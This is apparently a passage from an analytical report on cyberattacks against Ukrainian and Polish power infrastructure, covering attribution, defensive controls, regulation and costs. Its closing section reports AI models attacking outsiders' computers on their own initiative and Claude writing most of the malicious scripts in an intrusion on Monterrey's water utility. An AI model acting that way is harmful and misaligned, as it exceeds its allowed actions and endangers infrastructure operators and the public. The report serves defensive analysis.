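The farm and the plant had no direct relationship apart from this network, as The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a route. It surveyed other organisations with private mobile networks and found that the same configuration is common in Poland.

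The attackers explored the plant's network from 18 to 25 December. They tried and failed to log in to its firewall with an account name linked to a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites. The choice of account name suggests that they were trying to use what they had learned at the farms against the plant.

At about 7:00 a.m. on 29 December the turbine and the water treatment system stopped. Staff said the attackers had switched the controllers off and locked them with a password. The attackers also disabled seven serial converters and three network switches, almost certainly with a script, in the same way they had disabled the converters at the farms. At about 7:30 the staff began to reset the controllers and reload their programs from backups, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff restored the plant so quickly that no customer lost heat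 or electricity.

Nobody at the plant suspected an attack at first. The company blamed the stoppage on contractors' engineers who were doing maintenance there, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. The attackers had wrecked the controller they came through and reset the wind farm's router and FortiGate. But the router ran old software that kept its event log through a reset, and without that log the investigators might never have traced the attack back to the wind farm.

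### Who did it

CERT Polska concluded in January 2026 that one actor was behind all the attacks it described at the time. It found that the servers and routers the attackers used, many of them hijacked, largely overlapped with those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear. The group was known for its interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

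ESET attributes DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. The program works much like ZOV, a wiper that damaged files at a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025 and that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both skip certain folders and overwrite small files differently from large ones. The attackers also spread DynoWiper through the victim's directory server, as Sandworm usually does, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. ESET acknowledges that Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland were covert, either spying or destruction disguised as ransomware, which counts against the attribution. Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, attributes it with moderate confidence to Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

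CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm took part, because it considered the similarities with the group's tools too general. The script that spread DynoWiper used a familiar Sandworm technique but shared no code with the group's known scripts. A second wiper, from the manufacturing company, did not help identify the attacker, because CERT Polska thinks a large language model wrote most of it.

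Both sides could be right. ESET's attribution covers only the wiper, and ESET suggests that another group may have broken in and handed the access to Sandworm, as happened in Ukraine earlier in 2025. But CERT Polska found that the attackers also used the Static Tundra infrastructure in the destructive stage, including to deploy the wiper. A handover would then have had to include the servers, unless both groups were using the same hijacked machines. This weakens the handover theory but does not rule it out.

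On 13 July 2026 the UK and EU member states attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* attributes sabotage of Polish heat and power plants to the same unit. The NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), a joint advisory with other American and allied agencies, lists Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among the industry's names for Centre 16's activity, but notes that these names may not match exactly. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out cyberattacks, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

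The British and EU statements include no evidence, though the governments may have intelligence they cannot publish. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), last updated at the end of July, still lists both attributions. The case for the FSB is currently stronger because both CERT Polska's technical findings and the governments' judgement support it. Sandworm, the group that attacked Ukraine's grid, belongs to military intelligence, a separate agency. If the FSB did carry out the Polish attack, Sandworm is not the only group willing to wreck grid equipment.

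### Separate sites with the same weaknesses

Thirty farms in different places might seem hard to attack on one day. That depends on whether breaking into one farm helps with the next. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers have a one-in-ten chance of getting into any given farm. If the farms are truly independent, the chance of getting into all 30 is

0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰,

which is effectively zero. If one password opens all of them, the chance is one in ten. In both cases the attackers can expect to enter three farms on average, but the shared password makes a simultaneous loss of all 30 a realistic possibility.

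The Polish farms were closer to the second case. Even if the attackers did not reuse a stolen VPN password, they found the same type of firewall at every farm, the same family of converters and a small number of controller models with default passwords. Dragos notes that standardised configurations make an attack repeatable from site to site, and that small sites often have tight budgets and fall below the size threshold for security regulations. In an alert reprinted as *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, CISA says the problem is not limited to one manufacturer and advises operators to require installers to change default passwords.

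The operator-screen computers provide the best evidence that shared passwords mattered. Where an installer had set a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived. CERT Polska does not report how many farms the attackers tried and failed to enter, so the share of the country's wind and solar generation that had the same weaknesses is unknown.

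## What the attacks share, where they differ and how much they achieved

Of the five attacks on grid equipment in Ukraine and Poland between 2015 and 2025, two certainly cut power to customers and a third, in October 2022, probably did.

| | December 2015, three distributors | December 2016, substation near Kyiv | April 2022, regional company | October 2022, unnamed utility | December 2025, Poland |
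|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Emails to office staff, then VPN with stolen passwords | Unknown, perhaps emails | Unknown | Server facing the internet | VPN devices at the farms |
| Position gained | Operators' screens and management systems | Computers that could reach grid equipment | A computer that could reach grid equipment | The utility's control software | Substation equipment at 30 or more farms, controllers at one heat and power plant |
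| How they commanded equipment | By hand, with the operators' own software | Industroyer, on a timer | Industroyer2, on a schedule | A script that used the utility's own software | Default passwords, then corrupt firmware, deletions and resets |
| People needed | A team at the controls for an hour | A team to prepare, nobody at the controls | Someone to schedule the program | Someone to start the script | Unknown, partly automated |
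| Power lost | More than 130 MW, 225,000 customers | About 200 MW | None confirmed, one line possibly idle for a short time | Undisclosed | None to customers |
| Time to restore power | Up to six hours | About 75 minutes | Not applicable | Undisclosed | Not applicable |
| Steps against recovery | Ruined converters, wiper, jammed phones, backup power cut, changed passwords | Wiper, failed attack on relays | Wipers | Wiper two days later, in the office network only | Destroyed controllers, relays and converters |

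### The common method and the exceptions

In every case the attackers had access well before they used it. The distributors' intruders had probably been inside for more than six months, and the October 2022 intruders for almost four months. The known periods of access were shorter elsewhere, at about seven weeks for the company attacked in April 2022 and three weeks for one Polish farm. These figures are all minimums, because investigators can date only the traces that survive.

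Working passwords seem to have helped the attackers more than software flaws did. They used stolen passwords in 2015, an administrator password and newly created accounts in 2016, and default passwords inside the Polish substations. This pattern is less certain for the initial break-ins. Nobody knows how the attackers got into the company they hit in April 2022, and they may have used known flaws in the VPN devices at the Polish farms.

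The attacks differ most clearly in how the attackers gave commands. In December 2015 and October 2022 they used the utility's own control software, while in 2016 and April 2022 they used programs they had brought themselves. Those programs still relied on ordinary commands to open breakers. In Poland the attackers used functions such as firmware updates and factory resets to destroy equipment, and left the breakers at the farms alone.

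All five attacks included a wiper, but it rarely prolonged the outages much because crews could still close breakers by hand. The sabotage did more lasting harm to the utilities' remote control.

### Who carried out the 2015 and 2016 attacks

Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services shortly after the first outage, SANS and E-ISAC report. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of five Russian cyber operations by Lennart Maschmeyer of ETH Zurich, cites a headline from 28 December 2015, five days after the blackout, that credited Ukraine's security service with preventing a Russian attack on power facilities. Some commentators suspected the outage was revenge for the sabotage of power lines to Russian-occupied Crimea a month earlier, but Maschmeyer finds no conclusive evidence of that. SANS and E-ISAC did not try to name the attackers, writing only that the motive and sophistication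 fitted a "highly structured and resourced actor".

The most detailed official accusation came almost five years after the first attack. On 15 October 2020, a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The alleged conspiracy included both grid attacks, the sabotage of computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017.

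The announcement says little about who did what to the power grid. It accuses one officer of developing parts of KillDisk, the 2015 wiper, but its list of the six individuals' acts does not mention Industroyer or the opening of breakers. It also says that KillDisk caused a blackout, although SANS and E-ISAC had ruled that out in 2016. The charges remain unproven, and a trial is unlikely while the six stay in Russia.

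On 20 July 2021 the US government updated its alerts on both attacks, according to CISA's *Significant Historical Cyber-Intrusion Campaigns Targeting ICS* (2021). The update to ICS-CERT's alert on the 2015 attack added a sentence that attributes the attack to "Russian nation-state cyber actors" but does not name the GRU or give evidence.

The public evidence of who carried out the attacks is mostly technical. The 2015 intruders left the BlackEnergy and KillDisk malware in the utilities' networks, and security companies associate both with Sandworm. The link for 2016 came later and was less direct. In October 2018, ESET published what it called the first evidence connecting Industroyer, the malware used in the 2016 attack, to NotPetya, which the United States and several other governments had blamed on Russia that February.

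ICS-CERT never established that the intruders used BlackEnergy to reach the breakers, which weakens this evidence. It is possible but hard to believe that one group planted BlackEnergy and another caused the outage. Both would have had to be active in the same three companies, and one would have had to run KillDisk just as the other's attack was ending. Sandworm is very probably responsible for both the 2015 and 2016 attacks, though the case that it is a GRU unit depends largely on intelligence that governments have not published.

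### The case that the attacks matter beyond Ukraine

SANS and E-ISAC call the 2015 outages the first publicly acknowledged to result from a cyberattack. Before then, only laboratory tests and warnings had suggested that hackers could black out a town. The precedent matters more if the method works elsewhere, and SANS and E-ISAC assumed it would. Their study is for North American utilities and considers how "the next attack" might differ at each step of the intrusion.

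SANS and E-ISAC thought the attackers' greatest strength was their capacity for long reconnaissance and for a synchronised attack on several sites, more than their tools or technical expertise. The intruders learned three different management systems within months and could presumably have learned a fourth in another country. Utilities in many countries also have features that SANS and E-ISAC list as possibly attractive to attackers, including equipment shared with other sites and central control points that command many systems.

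One of their predictions has held up well. They expected attackers to start looking for the VPN connections of trusted outside firms and remote support staff, and ten years later the attackers in Poland entered wind and solar farms through devices installed for remote servicing. However, nobody in Poland lost power. The main reason to think the method would cause outages in other countries is still that they use similar equipment, which is a good reason but doesn't prove that it would.

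The same study rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. Sceptics have concentrated on the point that a method can be new and usable elsewhere and still achieve little for its users.

### Maschmeyer's trade-off

Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations are a form of subversion, meaning that the attacker secretly exploits the victim's own systems to do harm. This looks cheap and safe compared with war. But the attacker has to find weaknesses in a system that someone else designed, exploit them and take control without being noticed, and then keep control until the harm is done. Maschmeyer says these demands limit an operation in three respects:

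- **Speed** is the time from the start of work to the effect. Attackers need months to study an unfamiliar system and prepare the means to exploit it.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Greater effects require wider or deeper access, which gives the victim more chances to notice.
- **Control** covers both the system and the consequences. Attackers control only the parts they understand, and the owner can take those back after discovering them.

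An attacker who improves an operation's speed, strength or reliability tends to lose some of the other two. Working faster leads to mistakes, and aiming for larger effects without being discovered takes longer. Maschmeyer thinks attackers can maximise at most two of the three, so operations usually turn out too slow, too weak or too unreliable to serve an important political goal.

He rates the 2015 attack as intense but slow, counting 19 months of work from the malicious email of May 2014. He also considers the attackers' control poor, since staff switched to manual operation and restored power within six hours. He adds that all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing, so he thinks the intruders succeeded more through luck than stealth. His source for the earlier discovery is a Ukrainian security firm, and ICS-CERT's public account doesn't mention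 it.

By Maschmeyer's account, the attackers' greater ambition in 2016 worked against them. They wanted a tool that could cause lasting physical damage and took 31 months, but the attack on the relays failed and power returned sooner than in 2015. Volodymyr Styran, a Ukrainian security specialist, told Maschmeyer that Sandworm's hackers are "just people" who "screwed it up at some point".

Maschmeyer judges the strategic value of both attacks negligible. The first affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population, and only a few Ukrainian outlets covered it, none on the front page. The second came around midnight, when most people were asleep. Of the five operations he studied, only NotPetya had a measurable effect, reducing Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. But its makers lost control of it, and it spread to 65 countries and hit Russia's own state oil company.

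### Replies to the argument

The comparison between the two grid attacks depends on where the counting starts. Maschmeyer starts both counts with the email of May 2014, which went to a distributor that the 2016 attack did not touch. The 31 months therefore include the 19 months before the first blackout, leaving

31 − 19 = 12 months

for the second attack. Slowik's earliest possible date for phishing at Ukrenergo, January 2016, gives 11 months. Counting the 2015 attack from the emails of March that year gives nine. On those dates the more ambitious attack took only about two months longer, which is weak evidence that ambition costs speed.

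Maschmeyer could answer that the attackers used in 2016 what they had learned in 2015, so the earlier months should count. That is reasonable, but it also means that some of the work only has to be done once. The attackers of April 2022, for example, could reuse Industroyer's source code.

Intensity presents a similar problem. Maschmeyer gives the 2016 attack his highest rating for severity because of the damage it could have done, although he says it achieved less than the 2015 attack. If he had rated only what happened, the 2016 attack would look slower and less successful, with nothing gained from the extra time.

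Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who had worked on cyber policy in the White House, makes a broader objection in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). He accepts that attackers must trade off speed, scale and control, but says the same is true of almost any military operation. American bomber commanders in the Second World War, for example, had to balance all three. Healey would add secrecy as a fourth variable, because some attackers accept discovery in return for speed and reach.

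In reply, Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) argues that a bomb keeps its explosive power even if the victim knows it is coming, while hackers can lose their access as soon as the victim finds them. The attack of April 2022 supports this argument, because a warning the day before was enough to spoil weeks of preparation. But if he is right about the distributors in 2015, discovery does not harm the attacker unless someone at the victim acts on it.

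Healey also thinks that studying operations one at a time misses both attacks that reach thousands of victims through a shared weakness and the combined effect of many small attacks. He adds that states had been holding back and might take greater risks after Russia's 2022 invasion. Maschmeyer answers that larger attacks are harder to control and that willingness to take risks does not remove the constraints. They also disagree about whether new technology, including AI, will loosen those constraints.

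The attack in Poland partly supports each of their arguments. Shared equipment and default passwords let the attackers wreck devices at about thirty sites in one day, much as Healey would expect. But the farms kept generating, so the attack had little effect on the power supply despite its wide reach. It is unclear whether the attackers lacked the control to do more or simply preferred to destroy equipment.

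In his 2021 article, Maschmeyer rejected the theory that the 2016 attack was a trial, partly because Sandworm had not used the tools again. He also wrote that the group had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine after 2017. Both points became outdated when Industroyer2 appeared in spring 2022. His better argument rests on a 2021 comment from Robert M. Lee, whose company Dragos had first suggested a "proof of concept". Lee told him it would be "extraordinarily weird" to stage a whole attack for that purpose alone.

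The evidence supports Maschmeyer's claim that the two blackouts brought Russia little, but his explanation is weaker. The outages were short largely because the companies had crews who could run the grid by hand, which has nothing to do with secrecy or preparation time. The same intrusion at a utility without such crews could have caused a much longer outage. According to Ewbank's (2025) review, Maschmeyer's later book *Subversion* extends the argument to Cold War covert operations, but more historical cases would not settle this point about power grids.

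### Compared with missiles and drones

Russian missile and drone strikes have done far more damage to Ukraine's electricity supply than any cyberattack. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November 2026, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Many hit substations, the kind of site the hackers had switched off. By 25 November some regions had no power for up to 16 hours a day, Ukrenergo said in LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026).

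The Ukrainian research group DiXi forecasts that up to 5.25 terawatt-hours of demand will go unmet in the winter of 2026–27, about 11–12% of the country's needs, even without major new strikes. The figures appear in Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026). The most electricity that customers could have lost in the 2015 and 2016 attacks together, taking the longer estimate of 75 minutes for the second outage, is

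780 MWh + 250 MWh = 1,030 MWh,

so the forecast shortage is roughly 5,000 times as large. At its expected peak of 6.7 gigawatts, the shortage would exceed the combined loss from both attacks in about nine minutes.

That comparison is between two cyberattacks and the total damage from a long bombing campaign, and the gap is much narrower for single events. After one night of strikes in October 2026, President Zelensky said that at least 550,000 families had lost power, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. The 2015 attack cut off 225,000 customers, which is about 40% of that number if each customer is roughly one household. Maschmeyer estimates that the load lost in 2016 would have supplied about 600,000 Ukrainian households, but this assumes that no businesses were using any of it, and a report at the time put the number of people affected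 at 100,000 to 200,000.

Missile strikes have done more lasting damage than hacking and have been repeated more often. Missiles destroy equipment, and Russia can hit the same area again before repairs are finished. Hackers have caused two or three known outages in Ukraine in eleven years.

Hacking during the recent blackouts has been minor compared with the 2015 and 2016 attacks. On 2 December 2026, when some Kyiv residents had as little as two to three hours of electricity, pro-Russian hackers defaced the website of the city's power distributor. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, reports no sign that they affected the supply. However, residents lost the page where they checked when they would have power.

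For a country already fighting an open war, hacking is a poor substitute for missiles, though it can accompany them, as it did in October 2022. It is more useful where missiles are not an option. Russia was not bombing Ukraine's power stations in 2015, and a missile strike on Poland would be an attack on a NATO member. The publicly known response to the hacking that wrecked equipment at thirty Polish sites has been a formal accusation and sanctions.

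## Ways to limit what one control position can do

In December 2015 the intruders took over operator screens in at least 17 local dispatch centres, which together controlled more than 50 substations, or about three each. Each centre could operate its own breakers remotely, but none could operate all of them. Dividing control this way limits what an intruder can do from one screen, but only if taking over each screen requires separate effort.

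### How many positions an intruder must take

A control position is a computer and login from which someone can operate breakers. Suppose, for illustration, that the three distributors had 51 substations between them.

| Arrangement | Substations per position | Positions needed for all 51 | Share lost if one position falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre for all three companies | 51 | 1 | 100% |
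| One centre for each company | 17 | 3 | 33% |
| One centre for each company, split between an east and a west workstation | 8 or 9 | 6 | 17% |
| 17 local dispatch centres, roughly as in 2015 | 3 | 17 | 6% |
| 17 local centres, each with three workstations for one substation apiece | 1 | 51 | 2% |

The real distribution was less even, since Kyivoblenergo alone had 30 of the disconnected substations. Some intruders also sent commands from their own computers directly to a management system's server, which may have given them access to far more substations than one dispatch centre's share.

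The table also counts each position as a separate obstacle, even though positions may share a password. The intruders had spent months collecting accounts, and if one administrator password works at every position, taking over 17 is little harder than taking over one. Shared passwords had much the same effect at the Polish wind and solar farms.

Regional control has a drawback. SANS and E-ISAC think attackers trying to hijack a distribution system may do best to spread out across the local dispatch centres. At one substation a minute, one person at a central screen would need 51 minutes to open the breakers at all 51 substations, while 17 people, each at a local screen, would need three. A script would remove that difference, but the 2015 intruders worked by hand.

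Whitehead and colleagues recommend allowing control from only a few servers and workstations, which leaves defenders fewer machines to watch and speeds up their response. A utility can do this and still divide control by restricting each of those machines to part of the network.

### Who may log in, and what they may operate

SANS and E-ISAC supported many of the safeguards that American investigators recommended after the attack. They also expected the attackers to adapt, and considered how the same group might get around those safeguards.

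Two-factor login prevents an intruder from getting in with a stolen password alone. ICS-CERT calls it a significant obstacle but "not a complete solution on its own", and warns against factors that a thief can easily take together, such as a password and a certificate file. An intruder can also use a contractor's or support worker's open connection, as SANS and E-ISAC expected, because the real user has already completed the login.

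A utility can limit the risk from remote access by making remote users connect through one closely watched intermediate computer and by ending each session after a set time. ICS-CERT wants operators to control each remote session much as maintenance workers lock a machine's switch while they repair it, with the same rules for suppliers and employees. People who only need to read measurements should get them through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. A "read only" software setting is weaker because an intruder might be able to change it. The diode prevents these users' computers from sending commands to equipment, but it doesn't work for people who need to switch breakers.

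A control system can limit each operator to an area of responsibility. SANS and E-ISAC give the example of one workstation that operates only the eastern breakers and another that operates only the western ones. Some products tie the area to the user name, some to the workstation, and some to both. Tying it to both protects best against a stolen password, because the password then works only at the right workstation. An intruder who hijacks that workstation while its operator is logged in can still control the operator's whole area, but nothing outside it.

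Some products check a user's authority against the company's directory server. The 2015 intruders had compromised directory servers, so with such a product they might have been able to give themselves control of a larger area. SANS and E-ISAC expected attackers who met a restricted workstation to bypass it and send commands directly to the control system. Area limits also make it harder for operators to cover for each other in a storm, so a utility would probably want an emergency override, which an intruder could try to steal.

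SANS and E-ISAC also suggest software that asks the operator to confirm a command. This protects better against mistakes than against intruders, because an intruder who controls the mouse can also click "confirm". Requiring a second person to confirm the command at another computer would be stronger, because an intruder would need two control positions to open even one breaker. But if the dispatch centres confirmed each other's commands, an intruder who controlled all 17 could approve every command, and would still need only those 17 to cause a complete blackout. The second person would have to work somewhere the intruder had not reached and use a separately managed account.

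The delay is a more serious objection, because an operator sometimes has to open a breaker at once to protect a person or a transformer. A utility could require a second approval only for an unusual batch, such as more than five breakers in ten minutes. An intruder could stay under the limit, but would need over an hour and a half to open 51 breakers from one position, which gives staff time to notice. An intruder using 17 positions could still open all 51 at once, so the limit would have to apply to the total across the company.

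### Checking commands and protecting equipment

SANS and E-ISAC propose authenticated commands as a defense against attackers who bypass the workstation. Authentication alone would have done little in 2015, and it works best combined with area limits. Without area limits, one hijacked workstation can send valid commands to the whole network, and an intruder can get around those limits by bypassing the workstation unless commands are authenticated.

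Signatures can also protect firmware, but ICS-CERT notes that the manufacturer must sign its files and the owner must check the signatures. SANS and E-ISAC add that sending firmware over a control network causes an obvious spike in traffic, which staff should notice quickly if no maintenance is due. In the 2015 attack, the spike would have come after the breakers had opened, so noticing it could have saved some of the converters but would not have prevented the outage.

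Whitehead and colleagues at Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a maker of protective relays, propose limiting people's access to the relays as much as possible. In their design, nobody logs in to a relay directly from the office or the control room. Communications pass through an automation device that blocks unsigned firmware, forged commands and unauthorised engineering access. The relays do not depend on the company's central login system, and engineers configure the relays to keep working when staff disconnect them from the network. A stricter utility could allow changes to the settings only on site.

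This protects transformers and lines much better than it protects the supply, because a relay will still open a healthy circuit on command. Changing settings on site also requires travel. SANS and E-ISAC expected attackers who lost remote access to a device to look for another computer at the substation, or to go there in person. Whitehead and colleagues warn that the port on the front of a device often still has its default password, so somebody who cuts through the fence could log in.

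### Cutting the connection and rebuilding

One distributor disabled remote access in 2015 but saved only one substation. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to disable remote access and how to pause all commands from computers that staff no longer trust. Whitehead and colleagues suggest building break points into several levels of the network, so that staff can isolate the affected part without shutting down the whole control system.

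The intruders at Prykarpattyaoblenergo took 20 to 30 minutes to disconnect the substations. If they worked at a steady pace, staff would have had to cut them off within 10 to 15 minutes to save half of them. A procedure that requires an operator to find a senior manager first would probably be too slow.

A warning from a neighbouring company could have helped more. The attack on the third distributor began about half an hour after the attack on the first, which was long enough to telephone a warning and decide to disconnect. SANS and E-ISAC recommended that Ukraine create an organisation to share such information and guide the response.

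Cutting remote access does not stop software that is already inside the network and running on a timer, like the program found after the 2016 attack. It also takes away a tool the operators need. An attacker who knew the procedure might provoke a disconnection, perhaps during a storm, and force the company to rely on field crews.

Spare devices and backups speed up recovery from an outage but do not prevent one. SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to work out how many spares they would need and to arrange help from suppliers and other utilities. Such help is less dependable in a coordinated attack, when several companies may need the same device at the same time. Spares of the same model as the devices they replace may also have the same weakness, so staff have to remove the intruders before installing the spares.

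SANS and E-ISAC recommend keeping protected copies of configuration files, control logic and firmware, and taking a complete image of some operator screens and data servers every 6 to 12 months. The 2015 intruders had probably been inside for more than six months, so restoring a recent image could have brought back their backdoors, while an older image might have been clean but out of date. To reduce this risk, SANS and E-ISAC suggest searching the images for newly discovered malware. They also recommend that utilities be able to rebuild a machine from scratch, using installation files whose integrity staff can verify.

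### Running the grid by hand

Manual operation still works after an intruder has defeated the other safeguards, as it did in 2015 for the Ukrainian companies' experienced crews. ICS-CERT warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation and needs a comprehensive plan for safe operation or shutdown. It told owners to assume in such plans that the control system would be counteracting their efforts.

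How many crews a utility needs depends on distances and on how long customers can wait. If a crew can reach and switch one substation an hour, 51 substations take 51 crew-hours. Restoring them within six hours then takes

51 ÷ 6 = 8.5,

so nine crews. A company with three crews would need 17 hours. These are invented working speeds, and snow, darkness or dead telephones would lower them, but they show how a company could save money on crews for years and discover the cost in one evening.

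Manual operation can also last well beyond the first night. The Ukrainian distributors went without full remote control for at least two months. A utility might find enough people for an emergency by calling in contractors and retired staff, but be unable to sustain that through a winter. Even with enough people, workers who have always relied on a screen may not know which breaker they can safely close first, especially when nobody can tell them the state of the neighbouring lines.

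SANS and E-ISAC suggest that a utility prepare to run its system as separate islands, which staff can recover one at a time if they cannot restore all the equipment quickly. Crews would then have fewer sites to coordinate at once, but engineers would have to plan the islands in advance.

### The American law that drew on Ukraine's example

The Ukrainian recovery gave some American senators the idea of deliberately bringing back older technology. Angus King of Maine, Jim Risch of Idaho and two colleagues introduced a bill in June 2016, six months after the attack, but it took two more attempts to pass. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources wrote in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) that the attack "could well have been worse" and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. The Act became law in December 2019 as part of the annual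 defence bill, according to Risch's *Risch, King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Becomes Law* (2019).

Senator Angus King's *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Included in Finalized 2020 Defense* (2019) describes a study of "retro" technology, such as analog devices and procedures under human control, that would isolate the grid's most important systems so that a hacker would have to touch the equipment to operate it.

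The law created a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories and a working group to write an engineering strategy. It authorised $11.5 million, which Congress still had to appropriate, and gave no agency new power to regulate. Participation was voluntary and open only to companies where a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. A distributor the size of one of the Ukrainian companies might well not have qualified.

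In June 2022, the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, published the results of a task force the department had set up. Participants from 35 organisations described 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, drew up a model network design for electricity companies, and built a searchable table of more than 75 security standards (CESER, 2022). The engineering strategy, published the same month, calls for engineers to consider cyberattacks when they design equipment, so that a successful attack does less harm.

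Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists much the same results. Neither account mentions a trial in which a utility replaced digital controls with manual or analog ones. The laboratories may have run such trials without publicising them, since details of a critical system's defences are sensitive. The law did not pay for any crews, and on the public evidence it produced useful reference material and a general design principle but left its distinctive idea largely untested.

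### What remote switching is worth

Going back to manual control everywhere would be a mistake, because remote switching shortens routine outages. When a tree falls on a line, an automated system can find the damaged section, open the switches on either side and supply the undamaged sections from another line. Without such a system, all the customers on the line may have to wait for a crew.

The Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) examined 266 such operations at five American utilities. The systems reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% and total minutes of interruption by up to 51%. These are the best results, not averages, and they cover only faults where the system operated. The trade magazine POWER gave its 2022 Smart Grid Award to PPL Electric Utilities for an automated system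 that had made outages fewer and shorter, though an award article is weaker evidence than the department's measurements.

A rough comparison shows what is at stake. POWER cites official figures that the average American customer lost electricity for more than eight hours in 2020. For a utility with 225,000 customers, the number cut off in Ukraine, that comes to

225,000 × 8 h = 1.8 million customer-hours

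in a year. The 2015 attack cost at most

225,000 × 6 h = 1.35 million customer-hours.

If automated switching prevented a quarter of the customer-hours lost to ordinary outages, about half the best result in the department's study, it would save 450,000 customer-hours a year. Three years of those savings would offset the loss from one attack like that of 2015. Successful attacks on any one utility have been far rarer than one every three years.

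However, 2020 was an unusually bad year. With four hours of ordinary outages a year, automation would need six years to make up for the attack, twice as long. The length of the outage caused by the attack matters much more. If the utility had too few crews and customers waited three days for power, they would lose 16.2 million customer-hours, which automation would need 36 years to make up for at the 2020 rate. A long winter outage also does more harm per hour than a short one, because homes get cold and hospitals run out of fuel for their generators.

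The sensible course is to keep remote switching and spend part of the savings on crews who can switch equipment by hand. That spending is hard to sustain because utilities justify automation partly by needing fewer crews.

### Which utilities the rules cover

American grid security rules mostly don't cover electricity distributors like those attacked in 2015. The mandatory standards, known as CIP, apply to the bulk electric system, which is essentially large generation and high-voltage transmission. Ted Gutierrez of SANS pointed out in 2016 that the Ukrainian attack was entirely at the distribution level, and that similar American facilities would be exempt except in very limited situations.

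If the standards had applied, Gutierrez found, remote users would have had to log in with more than a password and go through an intermediate computer. The companies would also have needed tested plans for response and recovery. He thought such measures might have slowed the attackers or led them into a mistake that staff could detect. He also found that the standards included little about backup power supplies, which the intruders had used to shut down computers and telephones.

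Even within the bulk system, the strictest rules apply only to the most important sites. This limit matters more as the number of small generators grows. Kessler argued in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* that rooftop solar, batteries and local networks able to run on their own would make a widespread blackout much harder to cause. He was right that losing one small site matters less than losing a large power plant, but small size is little protection when many sites have the same weaknesses, as they did in Poland.

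In March 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), which approved a new standard for "low impact" systems, the category that includes most computer systems in the bulk grid. Owners will have to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious communications to and between sites with outside network connections. The aim is to prevent a coordinated attack on many minor sites from having a major effect. At the same time, FERC (2026) approved a revised definition of "control center", intended to help companies identify the sites that need more protection.

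Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the standard requires companies to detect intruders but sets no deadline for acting against them. Haddad also wanted regional security centres and support for small utilities, and Ravnitzky wanted owners to divide their networks so that an intruder could not move from a minor site to an important one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission declined to add such conditions, noting that owners must already have incident response plans, but it encouraged the standards body to cover response times in future guidance. The 2015 attack supports the critics on response times, because operators saw it on their screens within minutes and still could not stop it in time.

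None of this extends the standards to ordinary distribution, which state regulators mainly oversee. Representative Frank Pallone explained in the Congressional Record that the SECURE Grid Act, a bill before the House, would renew and strengthen states' ability to include cyber and physical threats in their energy security plans. Such a plan would not in itself require distributors to use two-factor login.

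The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers electricity distribution operators, generally if they are medium-sized or larger. They must manage cyber risks, keep backups, prepare for crises, report serious incidents, and use multi-factor login where appropriate. A separate EU electricity code from 2024 adds duties for companies whose failure could disturb cross-border power flows. An EU counterpart of Kyivoblenergo would therefore have legal obligations that many American distributors do not. But the NIS2 duties are general, and they do not limit how many substations one workstation may control or require a set number of crews able to run them by hand.

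## What the precedent shows about an AI adversary

The intruders who cut power in Ukraine were people. An AI system could take their place in three ways. People could use one to carry out the break-in, a utility could give one authority over equipment that it then misused, or one could break into a utility without being asked. Intruders already use AI against organisations that run infrastructure. AI models have also attacked outsiders' computers on their own initiative, though the cases described below involved software platforms, not power grids. The idea of an AI operator misusing grid equipment is still conjecture.

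### People using AI to break in

In January 2026, an unknown intruder got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, during a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign, and Dragos examined more than 350 items related to the utility, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Anthropic's AI model Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data.

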